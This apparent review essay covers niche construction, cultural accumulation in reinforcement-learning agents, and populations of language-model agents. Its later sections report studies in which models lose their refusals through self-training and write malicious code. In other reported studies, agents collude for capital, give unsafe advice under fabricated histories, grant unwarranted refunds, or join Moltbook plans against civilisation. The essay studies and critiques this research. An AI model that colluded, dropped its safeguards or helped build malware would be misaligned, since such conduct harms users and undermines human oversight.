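
A simpler model by Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, shows how agents can make their world unliveable without eating anything. The world is a row of niches. Each niche has a state, a number that sets how many agents it can hold. The state is the sum of a fixed part and a part that the agents have built:

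built part now = 0.5 × built part one generation ago + everything agents add this generation

Each agent inherits a preferred state, a range of states it can tolerate, a mutation rate, and an amount by which it raises or lowers the state of its niche. Agents with a wide range survive in more places but are less fit in their preferred state than specialists are.

Suppose a world has one niche, with a fixed state of 0.6 and room for 600 agents. With the researchers' settings, each agent can add at most 0.0002 to the state per generation. If all 600 add the maximum, the state rises to 0.72 in one generation. An agent that prefers a state of 0.6 and tolerates a difference of 0.1 can't survive there, and neither can its children unless they inherit a large enough mutation. Selection does little to prevent this, because each agent's contribution hardly affects its own survival.

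All ten populations with a single niche died out, half after raising its state and half after lowering it. With more niches, agents can leave a damaged one while it recovers. After five generations without further building, only about 3% of the agents' change to a niche's state remains. In one run with 100 niches, agents repeatedly made a narrow group of niches uninhabitable, moved to the niches on either side and later came back. The population died out when some agents began to raise the state instead, because its mutation rate had become too low for it to adapt.

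In Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's simulations, having more niches reduced the risk of extinction but did not remove it. Four of ten populations died out with 20 niches, three with 50 and two with 100. These counts do not support their conclusion that populations go extinct only when there is a single niche.

They also conclude that populations regulate themselves, because niche construction stayed bounded even though it carried no explicit penalty. The settings partly explain this. In runs with 100 niches where agents competed for places within each niche, a niche in state e has room for 10e agents, and each can add at most 0.02. Together they can add at most 0.2e per generation, so the built part cannot settle above 0.4e. Since the state is the sum of the fixed and built parts, it cannot settle above five-thirds of the fixed part, however the agents evolve.

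The limit is much looser when agents compete across the whole world, because hundreds of them can crowd into a few niches. In nine of ten such runs, the population moved to one end of the row and then alternately raised and lowered the state there. This is better evidence of self-regulation, although construction could also stay bounded without any restraint if agents tend to leave damaged niches.

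Imposed change can also wipe out a population that has only one niche. *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2022) used an earlier version of the model, in which a climate function changed the niches regardless of what agents did. When the climate varied randomly, every population with a single niche died out. Populations with 100 niches could survive moderate variation if agents competed within each niche. This fits the environment-only hypothesis, but the two studies used different settings, so they do not show whether self-made change is more dangerous than imposed change of the same size.

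### When selection falls behind

Heyde and Mahadevan (2026), in *Self-propelled evolution on regenerating landscapes*, express the race between selection and self-made change in one equation. Their model has several types of organism, and each type becomes less fit as it becomes more common, because it uses up its resources. The average fitness of the population changes at the rate

σ² − εω²

Here σ² is the variance in fitness among organisms, ω² measures how unevenly the population uses the resources, and ε is the environment's sensitivity to the population. The first term is the gain from selection, and the second is the loss from the population's effect on its environment.

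Suppose 80% of a population belongs to a type with fitness 0.6 and the rest to a type with fitness 0.4. Then σ² is 0.0064 and ω² is 0.0864. If ε is above about 0.07, average fitness falls even though selection favours the fitter type. When ε is very high, the fittest type keeps changing and the population follows it only slowly.

Selection can fall behind even when the environment changes slowly compared with births and deaths. In *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (2026), Champagnat, Fritsch and colleagues explain that this happens because a rare type takes time to become common. If 1,000 individuals multiply at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, they take about 14 units to reach a million. The environment in their model changes on a similar timescale, which grows with the logarithm of the population size.

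Their main example has two species and an environment with a value e between 0 and 1. Species 1 has a birth rate of e and lowers e, while species 2 has a birth rate of 1 − e and raises it. Each species therefore uses up what it needs and creates the conditions that the other needs. While species 1 is dominant, species 2 grows at the rate

1 − (1 + c)e

where c is the strength of competition between the species relative to competition within each. If c = 2, species 2 declines until e drops to 1/3 and then starts to grow.

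Suppose e starts at 0.6 and the scale of the population is one million, so species 1 has about 600,000 members, while species 2 has 1,000. With one of the researchers' settings for the pace of environmental change, e reaches 1/3 after about 8 units of time, but species 2 becomes dominant only after about 29. For most of that time, species 1 remains dominant in an environment it has already made better for species 2. By the time species 2 takes over, e has fallen to about 0.08 and species 1 has shrunk to about 75,000. The equations are exact only for infinitely large populations, and simulations lagged behind their predictions even at a scale of 100 million.

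If species 2 survives its early decline, the two species can take turns being dominant indefinitely. If it starts with fewer than about 19 members, it dies out before conditions improve. Species 1 then keeps using up what it needs and eventually dies out too. Slower environmental change makes this double extinction more likely, because species 2 has to wait longer for better conditions. At three-tenths of the original pace, species 2 must start with about 17,500 members to survive.

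The pacing hypothesis might suggest the opposite, but it assumes a population that learns to cope with what it makes. These species cannot learn, and the model does not allow new mutants, so nothing can replace a type that has died out.

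## Reinforcement-learning agents that accumulate knowledge over generations

JaxLife's agents rebuilt their land but showed little sign of learning from one another. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that cannot alter their worlds, but each generation watches the one before it and then tries to do better. These agents use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to get more reward.

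### Learning by watching

Agents can accumulate knowledge over generations only if one can learn from another, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee this. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) placed three identical-looking tiles on a grid, and an agent had to keep visiting them in a hidden order. It earned 1 for the first tile it reached and for each correct tile after that, and lost 1.5 for each wrong one. Experts in the same grid revealed the order as they collected their own rewards.

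Novices trained beside these experts ignored them, went to one tile, took the certain reward of 1 and stopped. The training algorithm adjusts each choice in proportion to the reward that follows, so a novice that earns nothing in an episode learns nothing from it, whatever the expert did. The researchers then gave the novices a second task, predicting what they would see next. This required anticipating the expert's moves, so watching now changed a novice's network even without reward. In most runs these novices outscored the experts. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and bore the consequences of its mistakes, then followed it.

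The novices could also become dependent on the experts. After about 500,000 episodes with experts, one agent began to lose its ability to solve the task alone. When the researchers had it do three-quarters of its training alone from that point, it kept the ability and did better on its own than agents that had always trained alone.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, moved the task into three-dimensional worlds and made the expert vanish and return at random during training, so that agents had to remember what they saw. They measured transmission from an agent's score with the expert present throughout, present for the first half, and absent:

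transmission = ½ × (full − solo) / expert's score + ½ × (half − solo) / expert's score

An agent that ignores the expert gets a transmission score of 0, and one that follows the expert perfectly and has perfect memory gets 1. Suppose the expert scores 100 on a task. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing would score 100 if the expert stays, 50 if the expert leaves halfway and 0 if it is alone throughout, which gives a transmission score of 0.75. A preprint of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports a transmission score of 0.85 in unfamiliar worlds with four goals, where the agents watched recordings of a human player. Each task had two equally good directions around the goals, and the agents consistently took the one they had seen.

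In a simple world, agents first learned to follow the expert, then to remember its route, and finally to find the route by experimenting. They then outperformed the expert, which wasted time by passing through the centre of each goal when touching the edge was enough. Agents that trained without an expert never learned to experiment this way. Copying can therefore prepare an agent to make its own discoveries, but in both studies the teaching stopped after one expert had taught one novice.

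### The equal-experience test

A chain of generations would be less impressive if one agent could do just as well by living longer. Cook and colleagues therefore compare a chain of G generations, each of which learns for T steps, with a lone agent that learns for the same total time. The chain passes the test if

score of generation G after its own T steps > score of a lone agent after G × T steps

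With five generations of 100 steps, for example, the last generation has to beat a lone agent that has had 500.

Cook and colleagues built two versions of the chain. In the in-context version, the weights of an agent's network stay fixed, and the agent stores what it discovers in a memory that it updates as it acts. A lifetime is a few trials at one problem, and each new agent has the same weights as its predecessor but a blank memory. In the in-weights version, a lifetime is a whole training run. Each generation starts from random weights and trains in a world that also contains the previous generation, which has stopped learning. They compare the in-context version to gaining knowledge and the in-weights version to gaining a skill.

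Newcomers in both versions see only what their predecessors do. They get no copy of a predecessor's weights or memory, and no reward for imitation.

In-context agents first need weights that make them good at learning from others. Training for a task with four trials goes like this:

1. The researchers set a new problem, such as a hidden sequence of goals.
2. An expert that can see the answer acts beside the agent. The researchers corrupt some of the expert's information, so it sometimes makes mistakes.
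3. The agent sees the expert at every step of the first trial, at about two-thirds of the steps in the second and at a third in the third. In the last trial it never sees the expert.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to increase its reward, and the process starts again with another problem.

An agent that ignored the expert would waste the early trials, one that copied everything would repeat the expert's mistakes, and one that could only follow would not know what to do in the last trial. Training therefore favours agents that copy selectively, explore for themselves and remember what they learn.

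The researchers then fix the weights and remove the expert. The first generation has only another beginner to watch. After that, the best performer in each generation teaches the next by repeating its own last trial, again fading from view as the newcomers' trials go on. The in-weights version never uses an expert, and the previous generation fades from view as training goes on.

### Three tasks

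In the number task, agents guess a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, gaining 1 point for each correct digit and losing 1 for each wrong one. In the goal task, an agent moves around a 7 by 7 grid and must reach three types of goal in a hidden order that does not repeat. The agent sees only the 3 by 3 squares in front of it, so it must find its predecessor and keep it in view to learn from it. In the third task, the travelling salesperson problem, an agent must visit every city by a short route when some or all of the cities' positions are hidden.

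Averaged over ten runs, the chains did better than lone agents in all three tasks.

| Task | In-context chain | In-weights chain |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequence | Beat lone agents and the imperfect experts used in training | Second generation beat a lone agent trained for as long as five generations |
| Goal sequence | Beat lone agents | Beat a lone agent trained for as long as four rounds of accumulation |
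| Travelling salesperson | Beat a lone agent trained on short lifetimes | Beat a lone agent trained for as long as five generations after two generations, then improved less |

The comparison is missing for the salesperson task. A lone in-context agent trained on long lifetimes made hardly any progress on that task, so outperforming it would have shown little.

The reason a lone agent does worse than a chain of generations is less obvious than it seems. In the in-context number task, each place has three possible digits, and a trial ends at the first mistake. An agent that never repeats a mistake makes zero, one or two mistakes before finding each digit, with equal probability, so it makes one per digit on average. Finding all 24 digits therefore takes about 24 trials, or six lifetimes of four trials. A lone agent with perfect memory and six lifetimes' worth of trials would do as well as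 a six-generation chain that lost nothing between generations.

Cook and colleagues attribute the lone agents' poorer in-weights results to primacy bias, in which a network gets stuck in habits it formed early in training. They tested this in the number task by resetting the last two layers of the network. Resetting helped lone agents, but combining it with generations worked better than either method alone. The chain's advantage therefore seems to come partly from starting fresh and partly from learning from predecessors.

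The test also favors the chain in one respect, because it counts only the experience of a single line of descent. In the in-weights number task, each generation has five members, so five generations draw on 25 lifetimes, while the lone agent gets the equivalent of five.

### Experts that were too good

More accurate experts did not always produce better learners. In the number task, in-context agents accumulated less if the expert in their training had been too accurate. Cook and colleagues think these agents relied on copying and did not learn to explore. Agents trained with very inaccurate experts also did badly, because watching those experts helped them little. The best experts for the goal task were still imperfect but more accurate, probably because agents needed a strong incentive to learn the harder skill of finding and following someone. Even with these experts, the agents' scores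 usually dropped slightly in the last trial or two, once they could see little or nothing of their predecessor. The review *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes a similar balance in cultural models, where a lot of social learning usually helps if there is also enough individual learning and exploration.

This failure resembles that of the maze agent that learned to head for red objects instead of doors. Copying the expert and finding the next digit lead to the same behaviour when the expert is almost always right, but to different behaviour when the agent has to learn from a fallible predecessor. The experiment does not show that these agents had copying as a goal, since a simple habit of copying would produce the same scores.

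### Who chooses the teacher

In the goal task, the researchers picked the best member of each generation for newcomers to copy. In a version of the number task described in an appendix, newcomers could watch the whole previous generation. For in-context learning, the researchers still listed its members in order of performance, so an agent could learn to watch whoever came first. The in-weights version is a better test, because a network with random weights starts with no information about what the order means and has to learn through its own reward which predecessor is worth copying. These chains still beat lone agents, which suggests that accumulation does not depend on an outsider choosing the teacher, at least in this simple task.

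In Goal Cycle, Ndousse and colleagues gave agents a visible sign of success. An agent gradually turned from red to blue as it collected reward, and turned red again when it made a mistake. People also use signs of success to decide whom to copy. According to Richerson and Boyd, this helps spread the practice of having small families.

### People take the same test

Chains of people do not always outperform individuals who have the same total experience. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) had 570 students play a computer game in which they combined materials into tools and used the tools to make totem poles. Some worked in chains of four, playing for 25 minutes each and inheriting the previous player's recipes. Others played alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days and kept their own recipes.

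The chains improved with each generation, but the lone players did much better, finishing an average of 285 points ahead, because practice left them more time to invent. After three sessions, they needed only 3.2 minutes to rebuild the items in their recipes, while the fourth member of a chain needed 8.7 minutes. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, long training made the lone networks worse at learning something new.

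Derex and colleagues doubt that it is fair to compare a chain of agents with a single agent given the same total learning time, since culture matters partly because nobody lives for several lifetimes. This is a good objection if the aim is to study inventions, because the question is then whether a chain can make something that no agent could make in one normal life. A chain can do that and still fail the equal-experience test.

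Knowledge can also be lost between generations. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes agents that played a computer game for two lives and then wrote advice for the next agent. Over ten generations, performance improved in eight of ten games, and agents had mastered the other two in the first generation. In two games, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. A message could describe only one strategy, which steered readers away from an alternative.

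Other recent models look at what agents can pass on besides actions. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) examines how agents can learn how their environment works by observing an expert, without reasoning about the expert's mind. In Kingsley's *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (2026), simple networks share their estimates of the hidden causes behind what they observe. A communicating population can learn to separate those causes under conditions where most isolated networks fail.

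### Agents that learned to farm

In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026), agents can change their environment by removing plants and carrying seeds and water. They live on a grid with water in the middle and get their reward from eating. The most nourishing plant is rare because an inedible weed crowds it out, and a third plant grows wild but provides little food. When wild food was scarce and agents gave enough weight to distant rewards, groups of four learned to weed in summer and to sow and water in winter.

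The researchers then made wild food plentiful again, but the agents kept farming. The state of the land cannot explain this, because it was reset to a random starting state every 1,024 steps. The habit persisted in the agents' trained networks. The imposed shortage of wild food had led the agents to change their environment themselves, and they continued to do so after the shortage ended. An experiment that compares imposed and self-made changes would therefore have to record which came first as well as the final state of the world.

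Farming failed in groups of more than about five, because some agents ate what others had grown. The researchers then let agents reproduce if their total reward passed an upper threshold, and removed agents whose total fell below a lower one. Each newborn received its parent's trained network. Farming spread as the population grew towards its cap of 32, although freeloaders could reproduce under the same rules.

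Hamon and colleagues call this social learning, but a newborn that receives its parent's entire network could equally well represent genetic inheritance. The design also leaves little room for a goal shortfall, because births depend on the same reward the agents learn to pursue.

### Societies whose goals change

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, built a model in which goals themselves can change. A string of 0s and 1s represents a society's technology, and another represents its needs, problems and goals. The fit between them, E, is 1 minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. The society's resources are

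length of goals × E − length of technology × (1 − E)

Suppose the goals are 10111 and the technology is 1011. They are one edit apart, so E is 0.8 and resources are 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 3.2. Adding a 1 to the technology or dropping a 1 from the goals makes the fit perfect, but the first change raises resources to 5 and the second only to 4. The society can therefore improve its tools or settle for goals that its tools already meet.

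More resources allow more attempts at change in each generation. Some changes spread only if they improve the fit between technology and goals, while others spread regardless. About 98% of runs ended with the society out of resources, but this figure includes many settings in which most changes were random, so it doesn't estimate how often real societies collapse. In the most durable setting, 11.4% of runs lasted 10,000 generations. When nearly every change had to improve the fit, many societies survived longer but stayed very simple, with strings averaging about 11 characters. Continual growth required strong selection on both technology and goals, and enough randomness to keep disturbing the fit between them.

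Unlike in Cook and colleagues' chains, inventions in this model can affect a society's goals. But those goals belong to the society as a whole. The model contains no individuals who learn, receive reward or reproduce, so a collapse cannot show that any individual's reward had stopped tracking fitness.

### What would let culture change the world

In Cook and colleagues' tasks, the hidden sequence and the reward stay the same across generations. Agents learn more of the sequence but cannot change it, and they leave nothing to their successors except their example. Because there are no births, agents have no fitness that could diverge from the reward.

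The artefact in the ten-step example, which gave more reward than mating but no offspring, would be a product of culture in the strict sense only if almost no agent could make it alone. This would be the case if making it took a recipe of 12 parts with three options for each, and an agent could make at most four mistakes in its life. A lone agent that never repeats a mistake would have about a 0.3% chance of completing the recipe. A chain of agents that loses no knowledge between generations would make 12 mistakes on average, which is as many as three agents can make in their lifetimes.

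The chains would also need births, inherited rewards and lasting artefacts that agents can use without knowing how to make them. In the language-model populations of *TerraLingua*, culture accumulated only when agents repeatedly reused and extended earlier artefacts.

Intermediate steps would also have to be useful. In the number task, agents receive a reward for each correct digit, so partial knowledge is worth copying, but knowing half a recipe brings no reward unless the parts are useful on their own. There should also be many possible recipes, because if the artefact were the only thing agents could invent, the experimenter would in effect have chosen the outcome.

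The rule for choosing teachers would also matter. If the experimenter picks the agent with the most reward, as in the goal task, the next generation will learn from an agent that uses the artefact constantly and has no children. If the experimenter picks the agent with the most offspring, the artefact user will never teach. A fair test would let newcomers watch whoever is nearby and use their own inherited reward to learn whom to copy.

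## Populations of language-model agents

Cook and colleagues' agents learned what they knew inside the simulation, whereas a language model has already been trained on a large share of what humans have written. Agents built on language models can write rules, guides and programs from their first step, so they produce lasting culture easily, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from their training.

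Studies of language-model agents fall into two groups. In the first, the agents build up a lasting culture but have no assigned objective to depart from. In the second, researchers test whether a model trained to a standard of conduct, such as refusing to write malware, still meets that standard after learning from its own activity. The agents in the second group change little in their environment.

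### A world where only text lasts

The main study of lasting culture is *TerraLingua*, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Its world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Twenty agents start with 50 units of energy each and lose one unit at every step. They gain energy by walking onto food, and they die when their energy runs out or at the age of 100 steps. An agent can give energy to a neighbour, take energy from one, or use energy to produce a child. A run lasts up to 3,000 steps, the length of 30 full lifetimes.

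Every agent runs on the same language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose weights never change. At each step the model receives a description of what the agent can see, any messages from nearby agents, and a short note the agent wrote to itself one step earlier. It also receives eight numbers that describe the agent's personality, including dominance and the drive to reproduce. Children inherit these numbers with random changes, so the outer loop selects among personalities.

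Artefacts are short texts that agents leave in cells. Any agent that reaches the cell can read, edit, take or destroy the texts, which can outlast their makers indefinitely. In one run, later agents used an earlier agent's path markers to find food. In one exchange, some agents posted orders to report to a certain cell, and others answered with manifestos for independence.

The artefacts are texts, which can change what agents know and intend but, unlike a contraceptive or a sweetener, cannot have physical effects. One agent created an "energy share hub" that readers were supposed to activate to transfer energy, but the world has no such function.

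### Deeper lineages without longer survival

After each run, a second language model read the logs and judged which earlier artefacts had influenced each new one. The depth of the culture's lineage is the length of the longest chain of these links. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, and the table shows averages for five of these versions.

| Version | Survival of the population, in steps | Artefacts per agent | Longest lineage |
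|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 |
| No advice about goals in the prompt | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 | 200 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 | 102 |
| Nobody can read artefacts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 |

The last version is a sham control, in which agents still spend turns making artefacts but nobody can perceive them. Lineages were more than three times as deep when agents could read the texts, even though those populations died out sooner, so reuse clearly mattered. But a lineage of 51 is surprisingly long for agents that could not read the texts. Those links must have come from agents' notes and messages, or from mistakes by the model that judged ancestry.

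The depth of 175 also overstates how much passed between generations. A population that lasts 1,671 steps spans about 17 full lifetimes, so there are roughly ten links per lifetime. Many of these links probably connect texts by the same agent or by agents alive at the same time.

Access to this culture did not help populations survive. Populations that could not read artefacts lasted longest, perhaps because their agents had less to process, as the researchers suggest. This difference in survival could also be due to chance, since each version had only five runs and the runs differed widely. But agents that could not read artefacts took energy from one another far more often, which suggests that the shared texts supported cooperation.

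In another version, the prompt told agents that they were driven by a desire to create. They made 9.6 artefacts each, neglected food and almost never reproduced. The populations died out after 108 steps on average, just over one lifetime. Griffioen and colleagues' agents, which learned not to mate, failed in a similar way. Both populations failed because the researchers had supplied a goal that left out reproduction, not because of anything the agents invented.

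The standard prompt gives agents no set goal and lets them choose their own. As in JaxLife, they therefore have no fixed inner reward that could be used to calculate a goal shortfall.

### Knowledge the agents brought with them

At step 30 of one run, before the founding population had lived a third of its maximum lifespan, an agent created a "Collaboration Wiki" with instructions for contributors. The concept of a wiki came from the language model's training rather than from generations of agents. So did the concept of a manifesto, which agents also produced, in one case with a line in Chinese. The researchers attribute much of the agents' cooperation to the model's earlier training on human feedback.

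Pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, cannot explain some other results. Each run has its own map, so agents had to discover where the food was and which markers led to it. Pretraining also cannot explain why lineage depth differed between readable and unreadable artefacts, because both versions used the same model. But it may explain most of the texts' complexity, since artefacts averaged 0.68 on a combined score for vocabulary and structure in the standard version and still averaged 0.60 when nobody could read them. Norms were most common, relative to the number of communities, in the unreadable version.

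Pretraining affects goals as well as skills. Yudkowsky's argument concerns ancestors who had no concept of reproductive fitness, while language models are trained on text about natural selection, contraception and addiction. One agent generated the statement "I am reproducing to continue my legacy." Such a population might keep having children despite tempting inventions because it was trained on text about evolution, or it might stop because it was imitating modern humans.

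Researchers could reduce this problem by using materials and rules with no counterpart in human writing. They could also give the same prompt to isolated copies of the model, since anything a lone copy produces immediately is not a product of the population's culture.

### Conduct after self-training

The second group of studies uses a standard of conduct in place of the outer objective. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after the models trained on tasks they had made for themselves. Four of the models used Absolute Zero, a form of self-play in which one model both writes and solves coding problems. The starting models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

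| Starting model | Safe answers to 400 harmful requests | Refusals of 160 requests for malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion | 64.0% → 59.5% | Not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | Not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The smallest fall in the middle column is 18 answers out of 400, which could be chance. But all four models also became less safe on two other sets of harmful requests, so chance probably doesn't explain the pattern. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

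The smaller coding model went from about 50 refusals to one. It may have learned to answer everything with code, since the test counts even useless code as a failure to refuse. The two base models are also poor examples of models losing good conduct, because they had not received the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and so had little trained conduct to lose.

An agent that operates a computer is a better example because it initially refused harmful instructions. A second program generated increasingly difficult training tasks suited to the agent's current abilities. After training, the rate at which the agent completed unsafe actions in 140 risky situations rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. It also complied with a request to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers.

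All these comparisons are between a model and an earlier version of the same model. None includes a copy trained for just as long on tasks from another source.

### When the weights stay the same

In some of Shao and colleagues' experiments, the model's weights never changed, so retraining cannot explain the results. In one, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote notes on what it had learned. With the notes in its prompt, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working or nearly working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

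The notes made the prompt much longer and came with an instruction to learn from them. Shao and colleagues did not test notes of the same length on an unrelated subject, so the contents of the notes may not explain the whole effect. The framing mattered, because the refusal rate recovered to 66.9% when the researchers told the model to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself.

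Another experiment comes closer to separating imposed change from self-made change. The researchers wrote short histories of past successes and failures that made bad shortcuts look successful, and gave them to seven leading models from 2025 in roles such as doctor and customer-service agent. In one case, the agent responded to a person with a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breaths. The models gave unsafe answers in an average of 71.8% of cases with the histories and in none without them.

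Shao and colleagues also let a service agent build its own history over 100 rounds with simulated customers. It behaved consistently until sometime between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began giving refunds regardless of what customers asked for. The researchers tested it on only ten questions at a time, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, the history the researchers wrote and the one the agent made led to the same kind of failure. This fits the environment-only hypothesis, but the two versions differed in too many ways to compare the strength of their effects.

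Conduct can also get worse without any change in the model's tendencies. Shao and colleagues let a program search for the best way to organise calls to a model that solves coding problems. The winning arrangement generated three answers and combined them into one, and refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the combining step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did. If the attempts were also independent, that would happen 0.363³, or about 5%, of the time. Attempts at the same request are not independent, but the calculation shows how a search for better answers can unintentionally remove refusals.

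Tools that agents write and store are the nearest thing in this study to lasting artefacts. Agents first wrote a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive file, then faced a similar task with a hidden danger, and behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The researchers did not compare them with agents that wrote new code for the second task, so it is unclear whether reuse made their behaviour less safe. Tools from outside were at least as dangerous. When the researchers hid malicious code in existing software projects, even the most cautious model agreed to adopt more than 92% of these projects.

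### Rule-breaking that spread and rule-breaking that died out

In Han, Xiong and colleagues' *Alignment Tipping Process* (2026), groups of eight agents played a game in which each agent decided whether to collude. Collusion succeeded if enough agents colluded. Successful colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2, failed colluders multiplied theirs by 0.8, and everyone else kept what they had. After each of three rounds, all the agents saw who had colluded and the outcome.

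The agents ran on Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained some copies not to collude, using either DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. When collusion needed four agents, 76.8% of agents without this training colluded, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. These percentages match 43, 32 and 20 decisions out of 56, so the samples were small.

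The same trained model colluded more over time in some games and less in others, depending on how many agents had to join for collusion to succeed. If two or four were enough, early successes drew in more agents. In one group trained with GRPO, the number of colluders rose from five to seven and then to all eight. If six or eight had to join, early attempts failed, and collusion often fell almost to zero by the last round.

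The payoffs explain much of this. An agent that colludes can lose as much as it can gain, so colluding is worthwhile when the agent thinks the odds of enough others joining are better than even. A four-agent scheme needs at least three others. If each of the other seven agents colludes 35.7% of the time, that happens in about 48% of games, so a few successes could easily persuade an agent that the odds favor colluding. A six-agent scheme needs at least five others, which would happen in only about 6% of games.

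Han and colleagues describe the spread of collusion as imitation, but an agent that cared only about its own capital would also respond to learning that most of its neighbours were colluding. To distinguish imitation from self-interested calculation, they could have shown agents how often others colluded without showing what the colluders earned, or shown the earnings without the frequency.

Their experiment with a single agent raises a different problem. The agent could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone or by running code, which took more resources but was more reliable. It faced hard problems after a series of easy ones. As that series grew longer, the GRPO-trained version of Qwen3-4B went from using code on 57.3% of hard problems to using it on 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

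The agent lost reward by doing this, although the researchers call the behavior self-interested. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, with 0.7 deducted for running code and 0.2 for reasoning alone. By those figures, the agent's average return on hard problems fell from about 2.5 to 2.0. It had carried a habit over from easy problems to hard ones, so it had learned poorly even by the measure of its own reward.

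A third experiment shows stable conduct more clearly. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some told to push it up and the others to push it down. Untrained agents increasingly stopped pushing in their assigned direction, while agents trained with DPO on similar scenarios kept such violations low throughout.

### Must a closed society lose its safety?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that no society of agents can keep evolving, stay completely isolated and preserve its safety all at once. They support this with a mathematical argument, examples from Moltbook (a social network for AI agents) and a small training experiment.

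The mathematics represents safe conduct as an ideal probability distribution over everything a model might write. In each round, the agents generate data, possibly filter it, and train on what remains. The society is isolated if its next state depends only on its present state and chance, with no new information about the ideal. A standard theorem then gives

I(ideal; agents next round) ≤ I(ideal; agents now)

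where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If nobody outside supplies information about the ideal, the agents cannot come to hold more of it than they started with.

This does not establish the claim. The inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so the information need not decline. Information about a standard is also different from obedience to it. If the standard is equally likely to be "turn left" or "turn right", agents that always turn the wrong way hold one bit of information about it, just as agents that always obey do. Wang and colleagues also define the ideal as a single fixed distribution. Because the ideal could not have been anything else, the mutual information is zero on both sides and the inequality is trivial.

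To get an actual decline, they add two assumptions about training. The first is that some kinds of safe behaviour have become so rare that they are often missing from the data. In a sample of 1,000 texts, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is absent 37% of the time, while one with a probability of 1 in 100 is almost never absent. The second is that training makes a behaviour rarer still whenever nothing similar appears in the data. If each such round removed a tenth of the behaviour's remaining probability, 12% of the original probability would be left after 20 rounds.

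This is a plausible account of how a model could lose its refusals by practising on harmless coding problems, which never require it to refuse. But the theorem applies only once safe behaviours have become that rare. It also counts a narrower range of safe behaviour as a departure from the ideal, so a model that answered every dangerous request with the same polite refusal could drift by this measure without doing harm.

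A closed society could also protect itself by keeping an unchanged copy of its original model and rejecting any update that made the agents behave less safely than the copy. This satisfies the isolation condition, because no information enters after the start, but it departs from the paper's simple training rule. Wang and colleagues propose a similar remedy of regularly comparing the agents with the original model and restoring an earlier version if they have drifted too far.

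The inequality no longer holds once there is outside correction, and the outcome depends on how strong that correction is. Suppose 2% of a society's safe answers become unsafe each round. Without correction, a society that starts fully safe would be 67% safe after 20 rounds and still declining. If people repaired a tenth of the unsafe answers each round, safety would level off at about 85%, and if they repaired only 2%, at about half. In a real case, Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model a short course of safety training, which raised its safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, most of the way back to the original 64%.

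The examples from Moltbook do not test the theory, because Moltbook is not isolated. People set up its agents, and one example began with a user urging AIs to overthrow humanity. The examples also vary in severity. Agents founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote scriptures for it, which looks like play. Others added detail to a plan for destroying civilisation. In a case the researchers classify as collusion, an agent posted a secret access key, and the replies included advice to replace it immediately. Wang and colleagues picked these cases by hand and do not estimate how common such behaviour is.

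The training experiment ran for 20 rounds with agents based on Qwen3-8B. In one system, a questioner and a solver trained each other. The harmfulness of its answers to 50 harmful requests under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale where 5 is the most harmful, and its scores on a truthfulness test fell. In the other system, agents talked to one another and stored summaries in memory. Their resistance to attack declined more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster. The experiment did not test either system with outside correction, which is supposed to prevent such declines.

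### Retraining or self-made change

Training a model on almost anything new can weaken what it learned before. Shao and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when users do not intend it. Shao and colleagues say their own findings differ because their models choose their own data. But they also report that safety fell when the self-made data contained nothing harmful, as would be expected if retraining alone were the cause.

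The mechanism that Wang and colleagues propose supports the same conclusion, because it would work whether the model wrote the data itself or a company supplied them. Self-made data could still have an additional effect if the loss of refusals changes what the model writes next, the kind of feedback that Pu and colleagues suspected in self-play. As with their experiment, testing this would require training a second model on an exact copy of the first model's data.

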